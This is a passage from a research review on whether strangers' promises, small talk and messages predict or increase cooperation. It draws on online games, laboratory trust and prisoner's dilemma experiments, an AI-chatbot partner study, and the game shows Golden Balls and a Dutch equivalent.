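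Embark's published figures do not link what a player says to whether that player then shoots. The A.V. Club reports that a neurology professor and a criminologist have contacted the studio about its players' behaviour. To test whether players' words predict shooting, they would need recordings of what strangers said before any shots, and would have to compare speakers with silent players in the same match. Comparing players across matches would repeat the mistake in the example above.

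### What fuller logs could test

Pardus, a browser-based space-trading game, has the kind of records such a test needs. For *Measuring social dynamics in a massive multiplayer online game*, Szell and Thurner (2009) had access to records of practically every action over three years in the game, which had 300,000 registered players, about 14,000 of them active. The data include private messages and players' lists of friends and enemies, timestamped to the second. Players may have only one account, which makes it harder to cheat someone and return under a new name.

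Szell and Thurner studied the structure of these networks, not the honesty of messages. They found that friend and enemy networks had very different structures, and that a player's friends tended to be friends with each other. Their results on communication support the theory that people who talk a lot tend to share many contacts. News of a betrayal could spread quickly among such players, so a liar would risk losing several partners at once.

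This gives close contacts a reason to talk honestly, but it does not show that they do. For a direct test, a researcher could use the same records to find pairs of players who had never dealt with each other, note who wrote first and what they wrote, and see who later traded fairly, gave help or attacked. Because players typically stay for weeks or years, the researcher could also check whether a friendly first message still predicted how the sender behaved a month later, which was impossible with the 48 hours of data on newcomers to Girl Friend BETA.

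## Experiments that let strangers talk before they choose

Even complete records of a game like Pardus can't show whether talking makes anyone more cooperative, because players choose whether to talk. An experiment can test this by randomly allowing some strangers to talk and comparing them with strangers who can't.

Comparing cooperation rates with and without talk does not show whether a message reveals anything about its sender. Suppose that 40 of 100 people cooperate when nobody can talk. When they can talk, all 100 might promise to cooperate and 60 might do so. Talk would then add 20 cooperators, but the promises would not help identify the cooperators because everyone made one. Alternatively, 40 people might still cooperate and be the only ones who promise. Talk would then leave the cooperation rate unchanged, but the promises would identify every cooperator. To tell these cases apart,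 researchers have to record what each person said and what that person then did.

### How much talk raises cooperation

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect of talk on cooperation. He expressed the effect as *d*, the difference in average cooperation with and without talk, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The last column below uses a common conversion for yes-or-no choices and is only a rough guide.

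| Kind of talk | *d* | Cooperation with talk, if 40% cooperate without it |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 1.01 | 81% |
| Face-to-face discussion | 1.21 | 86% |
| Written messages | 0.46 | 61% |

These effects are large, given that talk doesn't change the payoffs. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, drew on six decades of research to compare nine features of such games. They first compared average cooperation across studies with nearly 230,000 participants. They also analysed 909 effects from experiments that varied one of the features, because experiments that allow talk may differ from the rest in other ways. Talk and sanctions (rewards and punishments for what players do) raised cooperation most. Paying participants made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people are this cooperative only when nothing is at stake.

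Balliet also found that talk helped more in larger groups. Takano and colleagues suggested the opposite about messages in Girl Friend BETA, though a laboratory group discussing a decision is rather different from a game group whose members post when they feel like it.

The gap between typing and talking may be smaller than it used to be. In *Communication, Expectations and Trust*, Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2020) had students in Hawaii talk in groups of four for ten minutes, then play the standard trust game with a member of their group. The average amount entrusted to a partner, out of $10, rose from $5.83 to $9.17 after students talked face to face, from $4.17 to $8.42 after they talked in a Facebook group, and from $6.67 to $9.83 after they chatted anonymously online. It fell slightly among students who spent the ten minutes browsing the web. Abatayo and colleagues conclude that the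 three media were equally effective, but each average comes from only 12 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Earlier results conflict. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, groups of four cooperated more after talking only if they could see one another, but in one cited by Abatayo and colleagues, anonymous chat about the game raised trust as much as meeting in person. Ten minutes of typed conversation is more like a meeting than a 30-character greeting, so Balliet's lower figure for written messages is probably the better guide to a mobile game.

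### When trust rises faster than cooperation

Talk can also make people expect more cooperation than they get. In *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024) had 144 people at the University of Potsdam play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a different partner each time. They played the first game without talking. Before the second, they chatted online for five minutes about anything except who they were. At three points they said whether they thought their partner was more likely to cooperate or defect, and rated how sure they were on a scale from "blind guess" to "absolutely sure".

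| | Game without chat | Second game, before the chat | Second game, after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 44% | | 64% |
| Thought their partner more likely to cooperate | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Average certainty | 70% | 77% | 89% |

The trust row shows the share of people who answered that their partner was more likely to cooperate, and the cooperation row shows the share who did cooperate. Trust was 12 points higher than cooperation without the chat and 22 points higher after it, but these gaps don't measure how much people overestimated their partners. If everyone had correctly judged that a partner had a 64% chance of cooperating, all of them would have answered that cooperation was more likely, and the table would show 100% trust.

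Converting the certainty ratings into probabilities gives a fairer comparison. On a scale from 0% for a blind guess to 100% for complete certainty, someone who is 70% certain of cooperation can be treated as giving it an 85% chance, and someone 70% certain of defection as giving cooperation a 15% chance. If optimists and pessimists were equally certain, the average expected chance of cooperation was about 54% in the first game, 70% before the chat and 82% after it. Bruttel and Petrishcheva calculated this for each person at the last stage and got an average of 83%. When they asked people directly for a likelihood, the average answer was 79%.

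People who knew that a chat was coming expected about 70% to cooperate, close to the 64% who did. The chat then raised their estimates to 15 to 19 points above the actual rate.

That should not happen if people know how much they can learn from a chat. In the model that Bruttel and Petrishcheva use, a player starts with an estimate *μ* of the risk that a stranger will defect. The chat suggests a risk of *R* for this particular partner. The player's new estimate is a weighted average of the two:

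new estimate = (*ρ*₀*μ* + *ρR*) ÷ (*ρ*₀ + *ρ*)

Here *ρ*₀ is the precision of the starting estimate, *μ*, and *ρ* is that of what the chat reveals. If the two precisions are equal and *μ* is 40%, a reassuring chat that suggests 20% lowers the estimate to 30%, and a worrying chat that suggests 60% raises it to 50%. Across many pairs, good and bad impressions should cancel out, leaving people surer of their judgements but no more optimistic on average. In Potsdam people became both surer and more optimistic, so the chats seem to have been more persuasive than informative.

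In this game, defecting earns 30 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 10 points more if the partner defects, so a selfish player has more reason to defect when the partner is likely to cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the expected gain from defecting is 10 + 20*p*, which is about 21 points when *p* is 54% and 26 points when it is 79%. Cooperation nevertheless rose along with trust. This fits Farrell and Rabin's remark that people often want to cooperate when the other player does. But greater certainty that a partner would cooperate went with more cooperation only when the players had talked, so something about the chat also mattered.

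All participants in the Potsdam experiment played the game without talking first and with talking second, so they were not randomly assigned to talk or not. Bruttel and Petrishcheva chose this order because a chat in the first game would probably have affected the second. Players did not learn the results of the first game before playing the second, but some of the increase in cooperation could still come from having had more time to think.

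### Changing people and identifying them

In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, only player B writes, so B can't be responding to a partner who seems nice. Letting B players write raised their overall rate of cooperation, so the messages did more than identify people who would have cooperated anyway. The messages also didn't change everyone equally, because the B players who promised to cooperate did so more often than the rest.

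In a prisoner's dilemma where both players talk, cooperation can also rise because people recognise a cooperative partner and cooperate in return. He and colleagues tried to measure this effect separately in their Amsterdam experiment.

Free talk had raised cooperation by 56 points, to 77%. To divide up that increase, He and colleagues asked people how likely their partner was to cooperate. They used the treatments without promises to work out how often people with any given expectation cooperated, then applied those rates to the people who had talked freely, who had higher expectations. This gave a predicted cooperation rate of 62.4%, about 15 points below the actual one. They attributed those 15 points (26% of the increase) to the binding force of promises and the other 41 (74%) to "type recognition".

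The label "type recognition" overstates what the larger share measures, because the method counts any rise in expectations, including a rise in trust towards everybody. Before they had met their partner, people who were going to talk freely gave them a 52% chance of cooperating, compared with 38% among people who would choose before the meeting. Recognition can't explain that difference, because they hadn't yet seen their partner. Some of them presumably expected promises and thought that promises would bind, in which case the binding force of promises accounts for more than 26% of the effect. People also reported their expectations after choosing, so some who had defected may have excused themselves by saying that they expected their partner to defect too.

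After free talk, people could partly tell who would cooperate. Their estimates of the chance of cooperation were about 37 points higher for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected. The average estimate was 70%, below the actual rate of 77%, so unlike the students in Potsdam, they were not too trusting.

How He and colleagues classified the 74 people who talked freely shows how reliable the promises were.

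| | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Promised** | 54 | 7 |
| **Did not promise** | 3 | 10 |

Ninety-five percent of the cooperators had promised to cooperate, as had 41% of the defectors. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a speaker would cooperate rose from 77% to 89% with a promise and fell to 23% without one. Much of the information therefore came from the few people who avoided promising.

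In a separate test, the researchers had everyone choose between ways of dividing money with a stranger, and used the choices to classify 23 of the 74 people as social and the rest as selfish. Promises did not reveal who was social, since 86% of the selfish people promised, compared with 74% of the social ones. The selfish people kept 84% of their promises, and the social people kept all of theirs.

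Talk seems to have narrowed the difference between social and selfish people. After adjusting for sex and a few other characteristics, He and colleagues found that social people were about 41 percentage points more likely than selfish ones to cooperate when they chose before meeting, but only about 14 points more likely after free talk. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) report a similar pattern in groups where only some members could talk. Self-interested people cooperated if they had taken part in the conversation, while more generous people cooperated more whether or not they had.

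A promise in Amsterdam was therefore good evidence of what someone was about to do, but not of how generous that person was in general. That can be enough for a player who needs a partner for one decision. A group in Girl Friend BETA that wants help for months would want to know whether a newcomer is generally cooperative, which a promise about the next choice may not reveal.

Participants evidently thought promises were worth making, since thirteen pairs admitted making them in the treatment that forbade it. When He and colleagues told people to meet in silence, some used their hands to form an X, the label for cooperating. Three pairs swapped identity cards, so that each person held the other's as security. The researchers excluded all of these people. Including them would have raised cooperation after a silent meeting from 24% to 33%.

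### Small talk before an unknown game

Most greetings in an online game are not promises, so the closest comparison is with people who talk about something other than what they will do in the game. For *Small Talk as a Contracting Device*, Cashman, Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt (2023) arranged three-minute video calls between strangers who knew that they would play for money but not which game. Each pair then played a version of the Charness and Dufwenberg game, with one player as investor and the other as operator. The investor could stay out, which paid each player $3.50. If the investor went in, the operator could either take $9 and leave the investor nothing, or cooperate, which paid the operator $5 and gave the investor a two-in-three chance of $7.50.

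| | No contact | After small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who went in | 41% | 53% |
| Operators who cooperated | 41% | 56% |

The increase among operators is probably real, while the one among investors could more easily be due to chance. But the small talk on the call did not help investors choose whom to trust. Those who went in had a cooperative partner 58% of the time, and those who stayed out would have had one 53% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

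The extra trust didn't pay off either. Going in earned $5 on average if the operator cooperated and nothing otherwise, so it beat the safe $3.50 only if the chance of cooperation was above 70%. After a friendly chat, the chance was 58% and investors who went in earned about $2.92 on average, so an investor who cared only about money should have stayed out.

Since nobody recorded the calls, some pairs may have guessed what was coming and agreed to be nice to each other. Experiments that allow only unrelated talk have had mixed results. In a 1977 experiment cited by He and colleagues, 35% of people cooperated after irrelevant talk and 27% without any talk. Abatayo and colleagues describe a later experiment in which irrelevant conversation increased trust much less than conversation about the game. In another they describe, it had a large effect on trust among people who met through avatars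 in the virtual world Second Life. He and colleagues suspect that banning discussion of the game removes too much, since people reveal themselves by how they talk about fairness. In their own treatment without promises, where people could still discuss fairness, 43% cooperated, compared with 24% after a silent meeting.

In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they both cooperate, talk seems to help a good deal. Cashman and colleagues had pairs play the game twice and let some of them talk in between. In the second game, both players chose the stag in 30 of the 60 pairs that had talked and 11 of the 55 that had not. The difference was largest among pairs whose choices had not matched in the first game. Both players then chose the stag in 20 of the 26 such pairs that had a call and 1 of the 27 that did not. These pairs may have used the call to discuss what went wrong, though they did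 not know they would play again. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), too, pairs got better at choosing the stag together over repeated attempts only if they could communicate. These results support Farrell and Rabin's doubts about Aumann's argument that talk should achieve nothing in this game.

Babin and Chauhan (2023), in *Initiating free-flow communication in trust games*, had 270 students play a trust game on their own phones and let some pairs chat until the last decision. Chat raised the average amount that investors sent by $2.80, but did not significantly raise the share that responders returned. Only 23 of the 79 investors who could chat finished with more money than they started with, so most of the gains went to responders.

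Many pairs asked about each other's sex, race or hair colour, and only 11 of the 79 chats were purely about making a deal. One responder answered an investor's hello with "Sup, send me 50". Investors were much more likely than responders to start the conversation, which makes sense because they had to decide whether to trust their partner. Starting it had no detectable benefit for either side. By contrast, newcomers who sent more messages in Girl Friend BETA received more help. This may be because their messages went to a whole group that could choose whom to help, whereas each student had only one possible partner.

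### Excuses between repeat partners

People who play repeatedly with the same partner can compare what the partner says with what they have seen. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), 312 people in Nottingham played prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner. The computer reversed players' choices one time in eight. Partners saw only the result, so an apparent defection might have been an accident. In half the sessions, players also had to send a message with each choice, saying which action they had chosen.

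Because players sent the message with their action, it served more as an excuse than as a promise. A player who had tried to help and failed could say so, but one who had defected on purpose could falsely claim the same.

| | Help is worth twice its cost | Help is worth 1.5 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round, without messages | 47% | 39% |
| Cooperated in the first round, with messages | 60% | 28% |
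| Messages that matched the player's choice | 78% | 68% |
| Chose cooperation, all rounds with messages | 44% | 21% |
| Of those who claimed to have cooperated, share who had | 67% | 38% |

The last row is calculated from the frequencies that Arechar and colleagues report for each combination of choice and message. In both versions, a claim to have cooperated raised the chance that the sender had done so, from 44% to 67% where help was worth more and from 21% to 38% where it was worth less. Most people who made the claim in the second version were therefore lying, even though two thirds of all messages there were true, because many of the true messages were admissions of defection.

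Excuses were less believable than claims in general, because a partner needs an excuse only when the screen shows a defection. When partners shown as defecting claimed they had meant to cooperate, the claim was true 24% of the time in the version where help was worth more and 8% in the version where it was worth less. Players seem to have sensed the difference, as they responded to such excuses with honest cooperation 33% of the time in the first version and 14% in the second. They also considered the partner's record. Where help was worth more, they forgave 52% of excuses from partners who had cooperated and said so in the previous round, but only 16% from partners who were making the same excuse for the second round in a row.

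Messages raised cooperation only in the version where a selfish player could already benefit from cooperating without them. The fall from 39% to 28% in the other version could be due to chance, although Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages that weren't credible may have made players more suspicious. The results fit the theory that free messages become less informative as the temptation to exploit a partner grows.

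### Public statements in a group of strangers

Excuses are less effective when players don't know who made them. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) put people in groups of four and paired them at random each round without telling them who was playing whom. Each player could see how often the group had cooperated but not who had cooperated. In theory, members could have kept everyone cooperating by threatening to defect permanently if anyone defected.

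In some sessions, players made anonymous public announcements before playing. They could say that they would cooperate, that they would defect or that they were "not sure", and they could recommend actions to others. In one treatment they did this every round. In another they did it every four rounds and could revise their announcements three times after seeing everyone else's. A third treatment added pledges with a penalty attached. The table shows how often players cooperated in the round after each announcement.

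| Announcement about own play | Every round | With revisions | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 64% | 75% | 89% |
| Not sure | 45% | 55% | 37% |
| Defect | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| All players | 55% | 70% | 52% |

The announcements were clearly informative about who would cooperate, and players cooperated more when they saw more announcements of cooperation. But none of the three treatments raised cooperation significantly compared with sessions without announcements. This result is close to the second imaginary experiment, in which messages identify cooperators but don't increase their number.

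Camera and colleagues blame deception. In the treatment with an announcement every round, 40 people each played in five different groups. In 124 of these 200 cases, the player announced cooperation at least once and saw the other three members announce it too. In 42% of those 124, the player immediately defected at least once. If members can't identify the liar, they can only stop trusting the whole group.

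Pledges were meant to discourage false announcements. Any player could pay 1 point for an audit of the group, which took 10 points from everyone whose action did not match their last announcement. A player who pledged cooperation and then defected on a cooperator would get 30 − 10 = 20 points after an audit, compared with 25 for cooperating. Outright deception disappeared, but announcements of cooperation fell from 61% of all announcements in the every-round treatment to 32%. Groups in which all four players cooperated were rarer than in any other treatment.

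The penalty for lying did not protect pledgers from players who said "not sure", because the audit never punished that answer. Such a player could defect on someone who had pledged, pay for an audit to keep the pledgers honest, and still earn 29 points. Defectors who had said "not sure" requested 46% of the audits, while cooperators who had kept a pledge requested 34%.

When players could type whatever they liked for two minutes every four rounds, everyone cooperated in the first round, and average cooperation was more than 30 points higher than in any other treatment. All of the groups discussed a plan for cooperating, but only 40% discussed how to punish someone who broke it. The result comes from a single session in which the same 20 people formed new groups five times, so a few persuasive people could have influenced most of it. Still, He and colleagues cite a later experiment by Charness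 and Dufwenberg in which restricted messages also had much less effect than free ones. People may be more willing to believe a message that the sender wrote than one sent by pressing a button.

### One conversation or many

Balliet found no significant difference between talk before a series of games and talk during it, but an experiment published by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler in 2024 did. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report in *Playing Against the Machine* that participants in the experiment played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which they saw their partner's action correctly 90% of the time. A chat before the first round raised cooperation by 53 points, and a chat before every round raised it further, mainly because players could return to agreements they had left incomplete.

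Anwar and Georgalos used the same payoffs with 234 people but removed the errors. Most of their participants knowingly played against an AI chatbot. One chat before the first round raised the participants' own cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so participants had little to repair in later chats. Repeated talk may therefore be most useful between people who make mistakes or leave things vague.

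Another group played with a human partner and chatted before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people with an AI partner under the same rules, which puts their cooperation rate at about 77%, but the difference was no longer clear in the last three games. No human pairs played without talking, so this experiment does not show how much talk helped between people. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move, while the most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate every time.

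Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Threats are tempting to abandon because punishing a partner who has defected may end a partnership that is still worth having. In this game, each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected.

A threat to stop cooperating can deter people from defecting even if people carry it out only half the time. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a player could expect four more rounds after the first. Two players who cooperated throughout would each earn 30 points a round, or 150 in all. A player who always defected would earn 37 in the first round and, if the partner then stopped cooperating for good, 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in all. If the partner kept cooperating, the defector would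 earn 37 every round, or 185. If both responses are equally likely, a defector averages 145 points, slightly less than a player who cooperates.

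## Which words go with cooperation, and whether listeners notice

On *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009, a broken promise could cost the other player more than a year's pay, whereas in the laboratory it usually costs them a few dollars. Four strangers started each episode and two reached the final, where they talked briefly and then secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. Each cell of the table lists your own payoff first.

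| | The other splits | The other steals |
|---|---|---|
| **You split** | Half, half | Nothing, everything |
| **You steal** | Everything, nothing | Nothing, nothing |

The game is slightly milder than the prisoner's dilemma, because stealing gains you nothing if the other player also steals. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, recorded the choices of 574 finalists, who played for a median jackpot of £4,300. About 53% of them split. The rate was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and levelled off at around 45% for large ones.

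Just over half the finalists explicitly promised to split. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex and jackpot size, van den Assem and colleagues found that those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split. No other characteristic they examined predicted the choice as reliably. If the unadjusted gap was about the same, roughly 67% of those who promised split the money, compared with 36% of the rest. Hearing a promise would then raise a listener's estimate of the chance of cooperation from 53%, the rate among all finalists, to 67%. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, the same estimate would rise from 57% to 79%.

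Contestants chose whether to promise, so the gap doesn't show that promising changed anyone's mind. Many seem to have decided earlier. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, examined interviews that contestants gave before the game and their opponents did not see. Of the 68 finalists who had told the interviewer they would split, 69% did. Of the 80 who had said they would steal, 29% split. The finalists had little reason to mislead the interviewer, yet their statements predicted their choices only slightly better than promises to an opponent did.

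The contestants were also an unusual group. They applied to be on the show, and the producers wanted "a good mix of characters". Contestants then voted two people out before the final, and the finalists made their choices in front of millions of viewers. Some may have split to avoid looking greedy or stolen to avoid looking foolish. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to strangers who meet in private.

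### Promises that people volunteer

A Dutch show with the same final choice allows a comparison between players who volunteered a promise to share and players who gave one when asked. The two finalists made short speeches to each other, and sometimes the host asked one or both whether they would share. *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006) covers 69 episodes, in which players competed for a median of €1,683 and 43% chose to share.

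Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, report that 40% of players volunteered a promise. These players were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than the others, which implies cooperation rates of very roughly 73% and 23%. Promises that players made because the host had asked did not predict whether they would cooperate.

The researchers infer that people dislike volunteering a lie but may not mind telling one in reply to a question. A player who plans to grab the money can also give a pleasant speech that avoids the subject, but once the host has asked, avoiding it looks like a confession. If nearly everyone who is asked says yes, the answer doesn't distinguish cooperators from defectors. The host may also have asked mainly players who had not yet promised, which would have excluded many of the most willing cooperators.

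Asking a stranger for a promise can therefore remove useful evidence, because whether they volunteer one unprompted would tell you something. But a required promise might still make people behave better. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, found that mandatory free promises substantially increased cooperation in an online five-player game. So it may be better not to ask for a promise when you are choosing a partner, but to ask for one when you can't choose your partner.

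The British figures mix volunteered and prompted promises to some extent, because van den Assem and colleagues counted a contestant who answered "yes" when asked about splitting as having promised. This may be one reason promises seemed less informative on *Golden Balls* than volunteered promises did on the Dutch show.

### Statements that leave room for an excuse

Many finalists said something friendly that fell short of a promise, such as "you can trust me" or "I came here to split". Van den Assem and colleagues grouped them with those who made no promise. *Malleable Lies* (2019), which also uses data from a high-stakes game show, instead sorts statements by whether they are explicit and whether they depend on a condition. The table gives an example of each kind.

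| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "I will split." | "I will split if you will." |
| **Implicit** | "You can trust me." | "If we trust each other, we'll both go home happy." |

A contestant who says "I will split" and then steals has plainly lied. *Malleable Lies* calls a statement malleable if the speaker can later interpret it as true. After stealing, a contestant who said "I will split if you will" can claim to have expected a theft, and one who said "You can trust me" can point out that the words did not mention splitting. People who dislike lying but intend to defect should prefer such statements. Consistent with this, contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to cooperate.

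In the trust game, discomfort with lying could not by itself explain why some defectors make no promise, but defectors can also choose to be vague. A cooperator loses nothing by speaking plainly, while a defector must weigh the discomfort of an outright lie against the trust lost by being vague. Defectors who dislike lying enough will choose to be vague, so plain promises will come disproportionately from cooperators.

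Still, a conditional promise can be sincere. Many people want to cooperate only if the other player does, and "I will split if you will" accurately describes their intentions. A listener who plans to split could reply with an unconditional promise and see whether the speaker drops the condition.

### Laughter, touch and earlier lies

Burton-Chellew and West studied the behavior of 286 finalists, not just their promises. Their 143 episodes come from the first three series of *Golden Balls*, so they mostly overlap with those van den Assem and colleagues studied and do not provide independent confirmation. One researcher scored every episode without knowing how it ended.

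The estimated odds of splitting were about three times as high for finalists who started some laughter during the last conversation, which would raise a 40% chance of splitting to 66%. The odds were about four times as high for finalists who promised, which would raise a 40% chance to 73%. Physical contact was associated with stealing. Pairs in which neither player touched the other were the most cooperative, and Burton-Chellew and West suggest that some players who stole touched their partner in a clumsy attempt at manipulation.

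The researchers tested 17 characteristics and several combinations, so one or two results with p-values below 0.05 could easily be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the result for laughter (p = 0.002), but it might explain the one for touch (p = 0.016). Laughter may be harder to fake than a pat on the arm, although people who have already decided to split may also just be more relaxed and so laugh more. Players who type short messages to each other can't use either cue.

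Van den Assem and colleagues found that lies told earlier in the show did not predict who would steal at the end. In the first two rounds, contestants made claims about the sums hidden in their golden balls and could conceal a "killer" ball, which would cut the jackpot by 90% if drawn. About four in ten of the eventual finalists lied in the first round. The researchers suggest that contestants treated these lies like bluffs in poker.

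Opponents did not clearly punish the liars either. Burton-Chellew and West found that people who had exaggerated their cash received less cooperation, while those who had only hidden a killer ball did not. The first result is based on 30 liars, and van den Assem and colleagues found no such effect in the larger set of episodes. Lies that everyone expects as part of the game may be poor evidence about lies in settings where nobody has agreed to allow them.

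### Why a believed promise may not be repaid

An explicit promise was the best clue finalists had, but they did not clearly act on it. Van den Assem and colleagues estimated that finalists were about 8 points *less* likely to split with someone who had promised to split (p = 0.053), while Burton-Chellew and West estimated that they were *more* likely to (p = 0.06). Since the two estimates come largely from the same episodes and point in opposite directions, neither is good evidence of an effect. On the Dutch show, too, one player's promise did not seem to make the other share.

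van den Assem and colleagues think that contestants probably could not forecast what their opponents would do. They point out that contestants did react to unkindness, since they were 21 points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted against them. However, only 28 finalists were in that position, and resenting a known vote doesn't require a forecast. Someone can be quick to punish a past insult without being eager to reward a kindness that hasn't happened yet.

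Alternatively, contestants may have believed the promises but reacted to them in different ways. Splitting instead of stealing costs you half the jackpot if your opponent splits and nothing if your opponent steals. With the median jackpot and the rough rates above, the average cost is about £780 when your opponent hasn't promised and £1,450 when your opponent has. Believing the promise makes a fair-minded person more willing to split but gives a greedy one more reason to steal, so the two reactions could cancel out.

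*A Public Dilemma* describes a version of this in which players care mainly about their reputation. When the other player will probably steal, splitting is a cheap way to look generous on television. A promise to split makes that generosity more expensive, so it may not be in a player's interest to be believed.

Burton-Chellew and West suggest that the weak response could also explain why more thieves did not pretend they would split. Promises would then stay informative for the same reason cues do, because they bring too little benefit to be worth faking.

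### Paying outsiders to guess

A contestant's choice depends on both what the contestant believes and what the contestant wants, while the guesses of outsiders who are paid for being correct depend only on what they believe.

Chen and Houser collected 80 handwritten notes from a trust game with a third player. Each writer wanted the recipient to enter a partnership, in which the writer could then cooperate or take everything. In two versions of the game with notes, 68% and 52% of recipients entered the partnership, compared with 24% without notes. Chen and Houser then had 93 other people each read the notes from one version, classify every note as a promise or "empty talk", and guess what its writer had done.

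| | Number of notes | Writers who cooperated | Guesses that the writer cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that mentioned money | 22 | 32% | 71% |
| All promises | 62 | 58% | 71% |
| Empty talk | 18 | 33% | 28% |

Readers were right 56% of the time, and Chen and Houser calculate that chance alone would have given 51%. Readers correctly trusted promises more than empty talk, but they could not tell which promises the writers had kept, and were right about 53% of them. Someone who trusted every promise and nothing else would have been right about 48 of the 80 notes, or 60%. Readers seem to have done slightly worse by trying to improve on this rule.

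Readers also missed a possible clue, trusting promises that mentioned money as much as those that didn't. Only 7 of the 22 promises that mentioned money were kept, compared with 29 of the other 40. Readers also trusted longer promises more, by about 3 points for every ten words, although these were no more reliable. Chen and Houser suggest that talk of money makes people think in a more businesslike and selfish way. Because there were so few notes and several clues to choose from, the difference in promise-keeping needs testing on new messages before anyone relies on it.

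Accuracy figures can also mislead when most of the speakers cooperated. In the experiment by Zylbersztejn and colleagues, 16 of the 26 strangers had cooperated, so a judge who always guessed "cooperate" would have been right 62% of the time. The judges who saw photographs or silent videos were right only 50% to 52% of the time, partly because they were too pessimistic. The French judges who heard the sound would have scored about 61%, based on how often they trusted each kind of speaker.

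A fairer measure is how much more often judges predict cooperation for people who cooperated than for people who defected. This gap is zero on average for judges who can't tell the two groups apart, no matter how many people cooperated or how trusting the judges are.

| What the judges had to go on | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Photograph (Zylbersztejn and colleagues) | 2.6 in France, 3.4 in Japan |
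| Silent video of the speaker reading a printer manual (same) | 4.5 in France, 4.0 in Japan |
| Silent video of the speaker addressing the other players (same) | −0.1 in France, 6.2 in Japan |
| The same address with sound (same) | 18 in France |
| Handwritten note (Chen and Houser) | About 7 |
| Clips from the Dutch game show (Belot and colleagues) | 7 |
| Two minutes of free talk with one's own partner (He and colleagues) | 37 |

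The figure for handwritten notes is calculated as if readers trusted kept and broken promises equally, which they very nearly did. The figure for the Dutch show is a difference in estimated likelihoods from a later experiment by Belot and colleagues, as described by van den Assem and colleagues. According to Chen and Houser, viewers in that experiment made some correct use of the players' sex and past behaviour, but hearing the players talk did not improve their predictions overall.

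Among the silent recordings, the only statistically significant gap was the 6.2 points for Japanese judges watching French speakers address the other players. Oddly, French judges, who shared the speakers' culture, showed no significant gap on the same videos. Zylbersztejn and colleagues suggest that people from a similar culture concentrate on the words and neglect gestures and expressions. But with six comparisons, there was about a 9% chance that at least one would be this strong by luck.

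Adding the words made a much larger difference. Zylbersztejn and colleagues also cite earlier work with the same speakers, in which listeners used promises correctly whether they met the speaker in person or only read a transcript. The useful information therefore seems to be mainly in what people say, particularly whether they promise.

The 37-point gap in the Amsterdam prisoner's dilemma is hard to compare with the others because the players could ask questions, press for an answer and reach an agreement. They were also predicting how their own partner would treat them and, unlike spectators, may have influenced that partner's choice with their own promise.

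### A thousand messages on a larger scale

Eighty notes are too few to study particular phrases. In *Investigating Trust Using Natural Language Processing*, Bradley (2024) collected 1,004 messages from an online trust game and used software to look for patterns in their wording. A receiver could stay out, which gave each player 8 tokens, or trust the sender. The sender could then share, which gave each player 12, or take all 24. Each message went to ten receivers, so Bradley could measure how persuasive it was as well as whether its sender shared.

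The first step was to sort messages by their plain meaning in the game. The last column shows what a receiver would earn on average by trusting the senders of each kind of message.

| What the message said | Senders who shared | Receivers who trusted | Average tokens from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a promise nor a request | 53% | 46% | 6.4 |
| A request for trust | 57% | 61% | 6.9 |
| A promise to share | 76% | 68% | 9.1 |
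| Both | 72% | 72% | 8.6 |

Receivers responded sensibly to promises. Trusting someone who had promised earned more than the 8 tokens for staying out, and trusting someone who had not promised earned less. But receivers also responded to requests that came without a promise. Asking them to "Choose In", the label for trusting, raised trust by 15 points, although the people who wrote this were not clearly more likely to share than people who wrote neither a request nor a promise. Receivers who followed such a request lost about one token on average.

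The software then grouped the messages into 112 clusters of similar wording, and Bradley tested whether trust and sharing in each cluster were higher or lower than the messages' plain meaning would predict. Receivers' trust differed significantly in at least 20 clusters, compared with about six expected by chance, so wording clearly affected trust. Senders' rate of sharing differed significantly in only eight, hardly more than chance would produce. Bradley had ten times as many decisions about trust as about sharing, so the test may have missed real clues to honesty. But nothing here suggests that a careful reader could learn much from style beyond the promise itself.

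Receivers misjudged some of the clusters. They trusted the bare statement "I will choose Left" (the label for sharing) less than other promises, although its 24 senders were just as honest. They favored promises that also described the outcome for both players. This fits the preference for longer notes in Chen and Houser's experiment, and in both cases the extra words were poor evidence of greater honesty.

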